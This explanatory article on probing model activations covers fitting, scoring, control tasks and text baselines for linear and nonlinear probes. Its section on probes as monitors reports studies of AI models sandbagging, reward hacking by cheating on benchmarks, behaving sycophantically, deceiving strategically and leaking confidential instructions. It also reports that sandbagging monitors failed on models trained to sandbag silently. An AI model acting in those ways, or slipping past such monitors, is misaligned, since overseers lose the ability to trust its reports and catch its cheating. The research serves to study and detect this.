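# What linear probes and other probes show about a model's internals

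## What is a probe, and what can one claim from it?

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out whether those numbers carry information about some property, such as a word's part of speech or the mood of a film review. Probing is one of the most common methods in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models, partly because it takes little computing power. Interpreting the results is harder. If a probe correctly predicts the mood of nine reviews in ten, that is informative, but people have drawn conclusions of very different strength from such results, and some of those conclusions require experiments other than probing.

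### What a probe reads

Most current probing work is on transformer language models. These models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. They first turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, processes each position separately.

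Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the rule for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

so that the vector after layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network produces at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the output layer converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

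No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect one coordinate to stand for "negative mood". A concept may instead lie along a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Its weak form covers only some concepts, while its strong form covers all of them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong form, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week.

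### Making and scoring a probe

The example throughout is sentiment, the positive or negative mood of a text. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses film reviews written from a template, in which the speaker describes the movie with an adjective and then says whether they enjoyed or hated it. It uses 85 adjectives, 30 of them reserved for testing.

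The procedure has four steps. The researcher freezes the model, so that nothing done later can alter its weights. They then run the labelled texts through it and save the activation at a chosen layer and position, here the position of the adjective. Next they fit a predictor from activation to label. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w a list of weights and b a constant. In logistic regression, the usual choice for two classes, the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and fitting means adjusting w and b until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Last comes the test, on examples that played no part in the fitting.

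The probe direction is the direction of the weight vector w in activation space. A simpler method, which requires no fitting, is to use the mean difference, which is the average activation of the positive reviews minus that of the negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the two methods gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical directions, 0 means a right angle).

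The choice of examples deserves more care than the choice of training method. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Tutorial* give the example of a probe for sentences that mention France. If most of those sentences also mention Paris, the probe may learn to detect Paris instead, and an ordinary test set with the same correlation will not reveal the mistake.

Papers on probes often report accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the mix of classes and on the cut-off between the two labels. For example, a probe that labels every review positive reaches 90% accuracy on a set where 90% of the reviews are positive. AUROC depends on neither the mix nor the cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

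Suppose two positive reviews score 2.1 and 0.3, and two negative ones score 0.8 and −1.5. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off at zero, the accuracy is also 75%. Now add 3 to every score, as might happen when the probe is applied to a different style of text. The probe now classifies all four reviews as positive and its accuracy drops to 50%, but the AUROC is still 0.75. A high AUROC therefore shows that the probe ranks examples well, but not that the chosen cut-off works.

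### Where the method came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey, traces the approach to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word). Other researchers soon did the same with the internal states of translation systems and sentence models. Hupkes and colleagues called their version "diagnostic classifiers".

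*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image recognition, uses the word "probe" for linear classifiers and compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell almost continuously through the network, to 31% after the last block of layers.

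Alain and Bengio explained that result by saying that the layers make the information about what is in the photograph more convenient to use. A layer cannot add to that information, because it computes its output from its input; mathematicians call this the data processing inequality. To illustrate the difference, Alain and Bengio printed a picture of a lion next to a dump of an image file as raw hexadecimal code. The code held more information than the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time. A linear probe likewise measures how accessible a property is to a linear function, not how much information there is.

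Early authors were often imprecise about what a probe's results meant. Belinkov found that they wrote about the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations without defining the terms. Some took a linear probe's success as a sign that the network itself relied on the feature.

### From presence to a lasting edit

To say that a language model "represents" the sentiment of a review means, at minimum, that the information is present in the activations, so some predictor, however complex, could recover it. This is a weak claim, because the vectors entering the first layer, taken together, still contain the whole review, and a good enough predictor could work out the sentiment from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that to measure how much information is present, one should use the best-performing probe available, regardless of its complexity.

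Calling sentiment linearly decodable is a stronger claim than calling it decodable, because it means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is enough to predict sentiment on held-out data. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe to LLaMA2-7B activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. The probe separated negative from positive examples with 83.1% accuracy on the test set. A control task, which trains the probe on arbitrary labels, helps show how much of an accuracy like this could come from the probe's own capacity to learn.

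Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, though, so a probe that does well on them may still fail on new kinds of input. Tigges and colleagues applied their directions from the template reviews to random web text and looked at the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1% of scores. GPT-4's judgement of those tokens agreed with the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction, and logistic regression did best. This is decent evidence of transfer, but it covers only the extremes, and the researchers gave GPT-4's labels no more than a cursory check. They also tested 27 cases of negation, such as the word "fail" in "You never fail". In every case, the logistic-regression score at the negated word changed sign between the first and the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, so the later score depends on the context as well as the word.

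A probe can score well on test data and still fail badly when the inputs change. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) probed a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe recovered how much of the task remained, explaining 95% of the variation (an R² of 0.95). The researchers then changed the object named in the instruction, say from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed. It apparently depended on the images and not the instruction, so it tracked progress on a task other than the one in the new instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues call good performance on ordinary data "weak decodability" and reserve "strong decodability" for a probe that still gives the right answer, without retraining, after such a change. A second probe, trained on swapped instructions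 as well, did respond to the wording, but its R² on normal data was only 0.33.

A probe shows what an outside reader can extract from the activations, but not whether the model uses the sentiment in its later computation. Bau Lab gives the hypothetical example of a probe that counts the vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. Few people would conclude that the model decides anything by counting vowels. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) treats information about a property and use of that information as separate criteria for saying that a model represents the property.

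There is evidence that Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, uses a sentiment direction in its activations. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that the model classified correctly and removed this direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, they found the sentiment direction by searching for directions whose replacement changes the model's output, not with the logistic-regression probe. The test therefore gives less evidence about whether an ordinary probe would have found the best direction.

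Steering is a separate test of whether adding the direction to activations while the model runs changes what the model writes. Tigges and colleagues started from the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of their direction. The continuations became more and more negative in tone and stayed mostly coherent.

A weight edit makes the change last without intervention at run time. Wang and colleagues took the 16,384 rows, out of 352,256 in the MLP weights of LLaMA2-7B, that pointed most nearly opposite to their probe, and added a multiple of the probe to each. The share of positive replies to negative prompts, as judged by ChatGPT, rose from 36.4% to 54.8%. The model's average score on tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 34.0.

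Claims about use, steering and lasting edits are separate, and none follows from another. Steering does not prove use, because a steering vector can succeed by disturbing several concepts at once or, as Barez and colleagues warn, by working through pathways that have little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour. Use does not guarantee steering either, because a model may keep the same information in several places, and changing one of them could easily miss the others. In the Pythia experiment, removing the sentiment direction at commas alone accounted for 18 of the 38 percentage points lost, although commas express no sentiment themselves.

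A steering vector can be switched on only for the prompts where it helps, but a weight edit affects every input, including arithmetic problems. A successful edit must therefore also leave the model's other behavior unchanged. Even an edit that does this would not show whether the original model relied on the probe direction. Wang and colleagues showed that adding the probe to selected weights in LLaMA2-7B makes its replies more positive. This result is useful for controlling the model, but it is weak evidence about how the unedited model handled sentiment.

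### The families of probes

A linear classifier trained on labels is only one kind of probe. The kinds differ mainly in what the fitting optimises, and this largely determines which claim a successful probe can support. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. A geometric probe is fitted to find a particular spatial arrangement of activations. For example, the structural probes that *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews transform word activations so that the distances between them match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree.

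Label-free probes are fitted to the main division in a set of activations, without using labels for the examples. Tigges and colleagues found one of their sentiment directions by clustering activations into two groups and taking the line between the centres, though they had still chosen the reviews so that sentiment was the obvious difference. With causal probes, researchers intervene on the model during fitting or testing, for example by searching for directions along which replacing the activations' values changes the output.

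| Family | What researchers fit it to do | Claim its success bears on | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Predict a labelled property from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates | The property is linearly decodable at that layer, for inputs like those in the test | "The model uses this direction." |
| Nonlinear | Predict a labelled property with a small neural network | The information is present, for a probe of that size | "The model has already worked this out." The probe may have done the work. |
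| Geometric | Transform activations so that their distances or positions match a known structure | The activations, after the fitted transformation, mirror that structure | "The model computes with this tree (or circle, or map)." |
| Label-free | Find the main split or axis in a set of activations without concept labels | Some distinction stands out among the chosen inputs | "This is the model's own concept, free of the researcher's choices." |
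| Causal | Find or test a direction whose removal or replacement changes the output as the concept predicts | The output depends on that part of the activation, in the tested task | "This is the whole mechanism." |

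## What does a linear probe's success show?

The linear probe, the simplest of these families, always computes score = w·h + b, and researchers differ only in how they find w and b. High accuracy can mean that the model makes a property easy to read, but it can also come from a small training set, a careless split between training and test data, or a few telltale words in the text. Interpreting a linear probe is mostly a matter of working out which of these explains its accuracy.

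### Four ways to fit a probe

The formula scores one activation. A researcher can score a whole text by averaging w·h over its tokens, as the simplest monitor compared in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does. Four methods of finding w are common.

Logistic regression looks for the w and b that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The second term is the ridge penalty. It discourages large weights, more strongly as λ grows. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, explain why the penalty matters. If some w and b separate the training examples perfectly, doubling both makes the first term smaller, and doubling them again makes it smaller still, so without a penalty there is no finite best answer. They set λ by trying several values on validation data, which are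 examples reserved for such choices.

Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers and minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty. The answer has a closed form,

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where X has one row for each training activation, Y holds the labels and I is the identity matrix. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used this method to probe 25 language models.

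The mean difference sets w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class averages, and usually puts the cut-off halfway between them. Fisher's discriminant adjusts the mean difference for the spread of the data by setting w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where the covariance matrix Σ measures how the coordinates vary together among examples of the same class. The adjustment reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

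### Why two accurate probes can point in different directions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Two positive reviews lie at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and two negative ones at (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along the first coordinate. Within each class, the reviews differ only along the direction (1, 1). Fisher's discriminant discounts variation along that direction and gives (1, −1), provided a tiny constant is added to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible. Both directions classify all four reviews correctly, but they are 45 degrees apart and disagree about a new review at (0.5, 1), which the mean difference classifies as positive and Fisher's discriminant as negative.

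In a real model, probes that fit the data equally well can differ much more. With 1,000 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,096 independent directions are at right angles to every training activation. Adding any of them to w tilts the probe direction without changing any training score. Many probes therefore fit the same data equally well, and the data can't determine which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, calls this problem underspecification. The ridge penalty settles the choice by giving no weight to any of those 3,096 directions, which is a sensible convention but not a discovery about the model.

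Gao and colleagues measured the effect of the fitting method across six language models and six datasets. At the best layer, logistic regression with a tuned penalty averaged 86.6% accuracy and the mean difference 82.7%. For half of the model and dataset combinations, they also refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the training examples, and compared the directions. Averaged over layers, the mean difference was less accurate but gave a more stable direction. Tuning the penalty also made the logistic directions more stable, raising the typical cosine similarity between refits from 0.81 with a fixed penalty to 0.90.

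If several methods all classify sentiment well, that is good evidence that sentiment is linearly decodable, but not a reason to call any one of their weight vectors "the sentiment direction". Which vector works best for steering is a separate question that depends largely on the covariance of the activations.

### Why training accuracy means little

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. For p points in N dimensions, the number of two-class labellings that a boundary through the origin can separate is

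C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points yields at least one separable labelling of the enlarged set. It yields two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and the formula follows by repetition.

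A probe's constant b means that its boundary need not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding one dimension, so N is d + 1 for activations with d coordinates. When p is at most d + 1, the bracket contains every possible term and adds up to 2^(p−1), so the count is 2^p, which is the total number of labellings. In two dimensions, for example, if no three points lie on one line, a straight line can separate three points under all 8 labellings and four points under 14 of the 16.

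A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA2-7B, can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 examples, including labels from coin flips. With 8,194 examples, exactly half of all possible labellings are still linearly separable. The result assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no 4,097 of them lie on the same hyperplane. Duplicate texts, or activations that occupy only a few dimensions, violate this assumption and make arbitrary labels harder to fit. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that labelled activations from real models are often nearly linearly separable.

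### Splits and shuffled labels

The obvious remedy is to test the probe on examples it has not seen, which works only if they are not near-copies of the training examples. Datasets often contain several versions of one item, and a random split scatters these across the training and test sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of questions, in which one version conflicted with what the model had learned in training and the other did not. After a random split, the probe's test accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because many test items had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. Keeping both versions in the same set raised accuracy to 56%. Overlap between the training and test sets more often inflates accuracy, because near-copies usually share a label.

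A grouped split keeps all versions of an item on the same side of the train-test split. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends testing at the level of the claim, so a claim about new patients requires a split by patient even if the data are images. It also warns that test data become part of development once they influence a decision. This happens when researchers try every layer and report the one with the best test score, which is a common habit. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids the problem.

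Grouping does not always lower the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in worked solutions. Keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. The paper also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, and the AUROC was above 0.91 for every held-out type. This second test is more demanding because the probe must generalise to a type of error it was not trained on.

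Another check is to shuffle the labels, then train and test the probe again. Its score should fall to chance. If it stays higher, information has leaked between the training and test data. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran this check on three models that take images and text. Probes for whether the model had received a real image reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99, while those with shuffled labels averaged about 0.48.

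Passing this check is easy because shuffling destroys every link between text and label, including misleading ones. If all the positive reviews in a dataset were long, a probe could score perfectly by reading length and still fall to chance on shuffled labels. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a probe for whether a piece of reasoning was valid. The probe did well on validation data and dropped to chance with random labels, but its accuracy was at chance or below on a separate group of cases in which the model had been fooled. The probe may have been reading the model's judgment of the reasoning, which matched the truth in the training cases but not in the separate group.

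### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also score well on unseen sentences by memorising facts about individual words. The word "dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that recognises it can usually label it correctly, whether or not the model represents the sentence's grammar. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No model could have learned these labels from language, so a probe can reproduce them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. With ordinary shuffling, a word's label changes from one occurrence to the next, so memorising it wouldn't help on the test set.

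Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, a linear probe predicted the true part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the control task's random label with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are therefore poor evidence that it found more grammar. Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 points against 31.4.

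Low selectivity can be hard to interpret. Li and Subramani probed for two properties of words: the inflection, such as past tense or plural, and the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. For the dictionary form it was close to zero, although accuracy in the early layers was 0.8 to 1.0. They concluded that surface correlations mostly explained the high accuracy. That may be too harsh, because a probe can solve the control task only if the activations reveal which word is present, so a high control score is itself evidence that word identity is readable. The control works well for inflection, but the dictionary form is too close to word identity for it to be a good test. Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, such as sentiment.

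Control tasks test the probe itself. To test whether training contributed to the probe's success, researchers run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can often still recover a good deal of information. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied this control to a model that designs molecules. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained model and 0.581 on the untrained one, over the same 32,054 molecules. Probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained network. Training had clearly changed the model, since only the trained version could generate useful molecules, but these probes did not detect the change.

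The sentiment example is open to the same objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe on an untrained, randomly initialised BERT, an early Google language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The reading can still be true, since the information is there in a linearly decodable form, but we cannot credit training with putting it there.

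### What the words alone give away

For claims about language models, it is often most useful to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. A common version applies logistic regression to TF-IDF features, which are word counts with more weight given to rare words. This is the same kind of classifier as the probe, but with word counts in place of activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the strict rule that a probe is evidence about the model's internals only insofar as it beats the strongest such baseline, and that the margin is the result to report. Finding the strongest baseline requires trying several. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, the best of four text-only classifiers used sequences of three to five characters rather than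 whole words.

A probe with a high score may do only slightly better than a classifier that uses word counts alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that chose among ten emotions and reached 63.6% accuracy at layer 11, where guessing gives 10% and shuffled labels gave 10.6%. Word counts alone gave 54.6%, so the probe's real gain over vocabulary was about nine percentage points, compared with about 54 over guessing. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B.

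A model may still represent a concept when word counts predict the label about as well as a probe does. If sycophantic answers use distinctive words, then word counts and a representation of sycophancy will both predict the label, and results on that dataset can't distinguish the two. Researchers can separate them by changing the data so that the words no longer track the concept. *The Illusion of Intent* did this for probes that detect malicious requests. With the most predictive words removed, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probe now ranked most malicious requests as safer than harmless ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* rewrote prompts to examine probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly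 to the structured format of benchmark questions.

A probe can do well on held-out questions and still fail when the questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two variants of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and probed for the difference. The AUROC exceeded 0.9997. Grouping the data by question when splitting it lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02, and the probe transferred almost perfectly to a different set of questions in four of the models. But when Zolfaghari paraphrased the original questions, the AUROC fell nearly to chance. A probe could also detect fine-tuning itself, whatever the content of the data, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, so part of the apparent signal of dishonesty may have come from the training procedure.

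Subtracting a baseline adds uncertainty, because the baseline is also an estimate. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, probed for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training and corrected the scores for surface differences between seen and unseen texts. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the correction.

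### A perfect score on three kinds of reasoning

Philosophers distinguish deduction (applying a rule), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, represents these types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one per type, and saved the activation at the last token of each prompt. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe classified the questions by type with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set.

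The design has an obvious flaw, which Sahoo and colleagues included on purpose because it is common practice. Every deductive question came from one benchmark and every abductive question from another, so a probe that detected the benchmark would give the same answers as one that detected the type of reasoning. The benchmarks differ in subject, vocabulary and number of answer options. Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

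The experiment does not quite support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Because each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts also subtracts any average difference between types of reasoning. The accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented deduction and induction separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and they suggest a milder version that leaves out the benchmark label.

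Their other evidence points the same way but is weak. They tried steering the model from one type of reasoning to another on at most 15 questions that it had previously got wrong. Steering in the targeted direction corrected 40% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.286). The safe conclusion is that the 100% score gives no evidence for separate representations of reasoning, because the benchmark alone could produce it. A better test would put all three types of reasoning into questions of the same format.

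### Probes as monitors

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* shows that even a developer who only wants to catch a misbehaving model can need to know whether a probe reads the behaviour itself or something that goes along with it. The researchers tested monitors for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. They removed text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the prompt or the model's written reasoning, and also trained "silent" models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation and 0.51 on the silent models. For bias, it was 0.74 and 0.58. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the sandbagging monitor was useless on the silent models, where a developer would want a monitor that reads activations because the text doesn't reveal the behaviour.

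Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, had better results with reward hacking. An AI agent reward hacks when it earns its reward by cheating, for example by copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports such cheating in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. The probe was the mean difference computed from simple synthetic code examples. It transferred well beyond those examples and caught cheating that language models missed when they monitored the agents' written reasoning.

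The comparison with monitors that read the reasoning serves in practice as a text-only baseline. The text may still have contained evidence that those monitors missed, since an agent's code can reveal cheating that its stated reasoning omits. Goodfire also searched internet text for the passages that scored highest, and one was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests. Because the direction was fitted to code but also responds to English prose about gaming a test, it is unlikely to depend on quirks of the code. That supports a claim about what the model represents, although the top-scoring passages don't show how many similar passages scored low. The claim that models "know" they are cheating goes further, since a signal can accompany cheating without affecting the decision to cheat.

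Probes also predict well in other cases. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a linear probe on the activations from a model's written reasoning predicted unsafe final answers better than humans, language models and text classifiers that read the text. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) predicted whether a model would reveal its confidential instructions, using activations from before the model had written any tokens. The AUROC was above 0.90 even for new instructions and new attacks.

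A claim about prediction needs evidence that a claim about representation doesn't: a test on the kind of traffic the monitor will be used on, a cut-off fixed in advance and a count of false alarms. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* sets the cut-off so that the probe flags at most 1% of ordinary chats, then measures the share of deceptive responses it catches. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. If 1,000 of a million conversations are deceptive and the probe catches 800 of them, it will also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms will be correct. The opposite problem arises where agents cheat in 96% of runs, because a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time.

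A claim that a model represents something needs evidence that a monitor doesn't. The researcher has to rule out wording, format and source as explanations for the probe's success, even if those cues would be perfectly reliable in use. A spam filter can rely on the word "lottery" for as long as spammers keep using it, but its success isn't evidence that a model represents fraud. A representation claim doesn't need a low false-alarm rate or a good cut-off, though. An AUROC of 0.70 that holds up when the text is paraphrased and clearly beats the best text-only baseline is better evidence of representation than an AUROC of 1.0 from three benchmarks with different formats.

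### What success and failure license

A well-controlled success supports only a narrow claim, limited to the conditions tested. For the emotion probe, the claim would be that at layer 11 of this model, a linear function of the activation picks the right one of ten emotions for 63.6% of held-out descriptions, compared with 54.6% for word counts. If an untrained copy of the network scored clearly lower, we could add that training made the emotion easier to read. If the score held up on paraphrased descriptions, we could extend the claim to new wordings. Even both results together would not show that the model uses the information or that w is the only direction carrying it.

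A probe's failure is weaker evidence than many people have assumed. Belinkov quotes early papers that took low accuracy to mean that a model does not represent the property, but the probe may have had too little training data. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for traces of continuations that a model had considered but not chosen, and its main probe did not find them. It also ran a positive control, which is a test on content that a working probe should be able to read. Accuracy on that control was only 0.394 with about 218 training scenarios, which might have suggested that the content was missing, but it rose to 0.621 with 421 scenarios and 0.752 with 852.

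A probe's failure is therefore evidence against linear decodability only if the same procedure, with the same amount of data, succeeds on comparable information known to be present. Even then, the evidence covers only linear probes at that layer and position, and a nonlinear probe may still succeed. A failure to transfer is even weaker evidence. The AUROC of 0.51 on silent sandbaggers shows that those particular probes did not work on those models, but a new probe fitted to examples of silent sandbagging might do better.

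## What follows when a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails?

If a linear probe fails to read a property but a small neural network trained on the same activations succeeds, and that success survives the checks already described, the information is present in the activations. Even a large gap between the two kinds of probe doesn't establish that the representation is nonlinear, though many researchers infer this, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the inference. The gap can also arise because the researcher chose unsuitable labels, a probe had too little data, or the nonlinear probe worked out the answer itself from simpler information.

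### Kinds of nonlinear probe

The most common nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron, the same type of network as the MLP inside a transformer layer. With one hidden layer it computes

score = v·r(Wh + c) + b

where W is a matrix of weights, c and v are lists of weights, and r replaces negative numbers with zero. Without r, the formula would reduce to a weighted sum. These probes are often much larger than linear ones. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units on activations with 2,304 coordinates. That comes to about 609,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2,305 for a linear probe.

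A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of coordinates:

score = hᵀAh + w·h + b

where the matrix A holds the weight of each product. Polynomial probes of higher degree also use products of three or more coordinates. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, so researchers may restrict it to a single product of two weighted sums, (u·h + a)(v·h + c), plus a linear part. This needs only about 12,300.

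Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to prefer polynomial probes. Two models can have identical outputs even though one's final activations are a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's, because the output layer can undo the difference. A good family of probes should work equally well on both. Lee and Kondor prove that if such a family also has finitely many degrees of freedom and contains every weighted sum of its members, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one. Multilayer perceptrons of a fixed size also work equally well on both models, since their first layer can compensate for the difference. The theorem excludes them only through the condition about sums, because adding two such networks generally gives a larger one.

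Kernel probes compare a new activation with the training activations hᵢ:

score = Σ αᵢ k(hᵢ, h) + b

The function k measures how similar the activations h and hᵢ are. One option is exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones, and which allows curved boundaries of almost any shape. Using k = (hᵢ·h + 1)² instead gives a quadratic probe without writing out its 8.4 million coefficients.

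All of these probes score a single vector, but a text has an activation at every token. Researchers often average the activations or use only the last one. An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. In the version that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes, token t gets a weight aₜ from a softmax over q·hₜ + p·t, and the score is

score = Σ aₜ(v·hₜ)

where q, p and v are fitted. If q and p are zero, all tokens count equally, and if p is very large, only the last token counts. The full probe has several such "heads" and adds up their scores. Each hₜ enters through a weighted sum, but the weights aₜ also depend on the activations, so the score as a whole is nonlinear.

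EleutherAI found that attention probes with eight heads mostly beat linear probes on averaged activations. On a second group of datasets, where probing the last token worked better than probing the average, attention probes were not clearly better than a linear probe on the last token. An attention probe's advantage over averaging is therefore poor evidence of a nonlinear representation. The advantage may come only from attending to the right token, and training a linear probe on that token would test this.

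### The exclusive-or problem

A linear probe can fail on a property that depends on only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1. Suppose the label is their product, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. This is the logical exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, but with the positive and negative classes swapped.

To classify the positive points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correctly, a linear probe would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0. Adding the two inequalities gives b > 0. The same calculation for the negative points gives b < 0, so no line can classify all four points correctly. A line can classify three correctly, since x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the wrong sign only at (−1, −1). A straight line can separate the four points under 14 of the 16 possible labellings, and the two exceptions are this labelling and its reverse.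 The sign of the product x₁x₂ classifies all four points correctly.

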